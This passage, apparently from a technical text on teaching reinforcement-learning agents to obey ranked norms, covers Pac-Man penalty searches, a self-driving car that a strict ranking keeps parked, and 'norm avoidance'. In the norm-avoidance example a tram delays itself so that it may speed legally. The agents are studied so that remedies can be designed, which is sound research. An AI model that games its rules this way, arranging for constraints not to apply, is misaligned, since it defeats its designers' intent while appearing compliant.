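| 4 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 4.8 hours |

Each new objective also added a dimension to the grid, so part of the increase comes from the larger number of states. Choosing the policy and solving the linear program took at most a few hundredths of a second, so reordering the values takes little time once the hull is available.

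### The car that never leaves the garage

Even with unlimited memory, a designer may not want penalties that enforce a strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) consider a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car can take its passenger to the destination, or ignore the request and stay in the garage. Driving always carries some risk of a collision. If staying in the garage carries none, a strict ranking keeps the car there, however small the risk on the road and however urgent the trip.

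This would happen even with exactly calculated penalties. Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. To enforce the strict order, the penalty for a collision has to be more than 10 million, and a car trained with that penalty stays parked. The fault is in the ranking, which requires the car to stay parked.

One remedy keeps the ranking but adds a tolerance. The algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) first finds the lowest expected cost on the top objective, then keeps every action that comes within $\varepsilon$ of it. It then filters those actions in the same way on the next objective, and so on. The car can leave the garage if the added risk is below $\varepsilon$. But the tolerance applies to each decision, so small risks can accumulate. With a tolerance of one in a million, a car that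 makes 10,000 decisions could raise its total risk by as much as one percentage point.

### Searching for penalties

The 2026 alternative gives up exact calculation, which would be infeasible for Pac-Man anyway. It tries many sets of penalties, trains agents with each set and scores what the agents do. The score of a policy is

$$\zeta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{G}{G_{\max}}\right] + \sum_i b^{\,k_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{v_i}{M_i}\right].$$

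$G$ is the task reward in a game, and $G_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. For norm $i$, $v_i$ is the number of violations, $M_i$ is the most that could occur, and $k_i$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms can share a rank. The base $b$ determines how much more each rank counts than the one below. A large enough $b$ reproduces the strict order, while a $b$ close to 1 makes all the norms and the task count about equally.

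The base $b$ also determines how much risk is acceptable. In the garage example, suppose a completed trip scores 1 for the task, even if there is a collision. Avoiding collisions is the only norm, with rank 1, and each trip has at most one collision. If $p$ is the probability of a collision, driving scores $1 + b(1-p)$ on average and staying in the garage scores $b$, so driving scores higher whenever $p$ is below $1/b$. Neufeld and colleagues used $b = 10$ for Pac-Man. With that base, driving would score higher in this example even if almost one trip in ten ended in a collision. To limit the risk to one in a million, the designer would need a base of a million, or a rank of 6 with a base of 10.

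The score is only for comparing trained policies. The learner still receives ordinary penalties, which the search picked from the range 50 to 5,000. The search ran 100 trials for each norm base, using earlier results to choose which penalties to try next. Each trial trained five policies and tested each on 1,000 games. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a search with training runs of that length needs about 2,500 core-hours. This is a lot of computing for two or three norms, but the search runs easily in parallel and needs no model of the game.

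The researchers rescored the trials for HungryVegetarian, in which the duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points ranks above the ban on eating orange ghosts, using other values of $b$. Raising $b$ selected penalties that led to slightly fewer missed deadlines but many more forbidden ghosts eaten. The game score also rose, since ghosts are worth points. The researchers wanted the opposite trade-off, which a lower $b$ produced. But the search had aimed at $b = 10$ throughout, so it may have missed better penalties for other values.

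The search can also miss better penalties for the base it uses, $b = 10$. The different penalties made DQN agents eat fewer forbidden ghosts under this norm base and also reduced missed deadlines from 17% of games to 8%, so they score higher with that $b$ too.

Weighted sums have this difficulty in general. *LPPG-RL* (2025) notes that they need extensive tuning and domain knowledge, and that picking a strictly prioritised policy from a dense set of trade-offs becomes impractical as objectives are added.

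### Too small, too large or too late

A penalty has to exceed what the agent gains by breaking the norm, and that gain can depend on details unrelated to the norm. On the map with one tree, the threshold of $50 + 100\gamma^6$ includes the value of selling the wood six steps later. If the market were three steps from the tree, the threshold would be $50 + 100\gamma^3$, or about 122.9. A penalty of 110 would stop the merchant from taking wood when the market is six steps away, but not when it is three steps away. The designer can recalculate the penalty for each map, or set it above the largest gain the agent is likely to meet.

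Making every penalty very large creates other problems. The merchant that circled near its home under the ban on danger needed a second norm, the deadline, to make staying there a violation too. In the Pac-Man search, raising the penalty for eating ghosts lowered the score until both the score and the number of violations levelled off. When Pac-Man also had a duty to eat one ghost, setting that penalty too high could make it neglect the duty. A designer can detect these side effects with a score that includes the task reward and every norm, but would keep raising the penalty if they looked only at violations of the ban.

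Delay can also make a penalty ineffective. Pac-Man receives the penalty for not eating a ghost only when it reaches 100 points, many moves after it could have eaten one, whereas the ban on eating ghosts brings a penalty as soon as it eats one. Neufeld and colleagues blame the delayed penalty for the failure of agents trained on images to learn the two norms together. They plan to adapt potential-based reward shaping, which gives a learner small intermediate rewards for progress, but they expect this to be difficult because existing versions were not designed for norms.

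### Avoiding the conditions under which a norm applies

No penalty, however large, affects an agent that can arrange for the norm not to apply. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance. One example is the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which some people attributed partly to a wish to get around restrictions on going outside. Another is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, falls behind schedule, and then speeds.

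A larger penalty doesn't help. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the tram earns 10 if it leaves on time and keeps to the limit, 12 minus a penalty $r$ if it leaves on time and speeds, and 13 if it waits and then speeds legally. It will wait however large $r$ is, because waiting earns more than leaving on time and keeping to the limit, and neither option incurs the penalty. The penalty also had no effect on the comparison between the delivery robot's options in the rejecting sink, which left the robot without guidance, but the tram has not broken any rule.

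The thesis counts only some uses of an exception as avoidance. A car may drive on the pavement when something blocks the road, if the car did not cause the blockage and has no other way through. An agent may also cause an exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, if it has no other way to reach that goal.

In the proposed remedy, the learner tracks violations and reward, and also estimates how likely its actions are to cause an exception and whether it will then take advantage of it. The simplest version first minimises violations, then minimises the use of exceptions the agent is responsible for, and then maximises reward. Under this version the tram leaves on time, but when something other than the car blocks the road, the car drives on the pavement even if there is a longer legal route, because it isn't responsible for the blockage. A second version corrects this by comparing first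 whether the agent reaches its goal and then how fully it complies on the way. A third version also lets the agent benefit from an exception that arose while it was doing something legitimate.

On six test cases, an agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one, and the three versions did so in four, five and six. The cases had no random events and only a handful of states each. An agent counts as responsible if any other action would have made the exception even slightly less likely, so when events are random this rule could become as restrictive as the one that keeps the car in the garage. The thesis suggests a tolerance margin for this rule too.

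Sometimes the designer can prevent avoidance by choosing a condition that the agent doesn't control. Pac-Man's duty to eat a ghost has a deadline of 100 points, so an agent that never scores 100 points never misses it. A deadline measured in moves would prevent this, because the agent couldn't postpone it, just as the merchant can't postpone sunset. An agent can also avoid a duty to make amends. If it owes an apology only when it next meets the friend it let down, it can avoid the penalty by never meeting her. A daily penalty that starts when the agent breaks its promise would prevent this.
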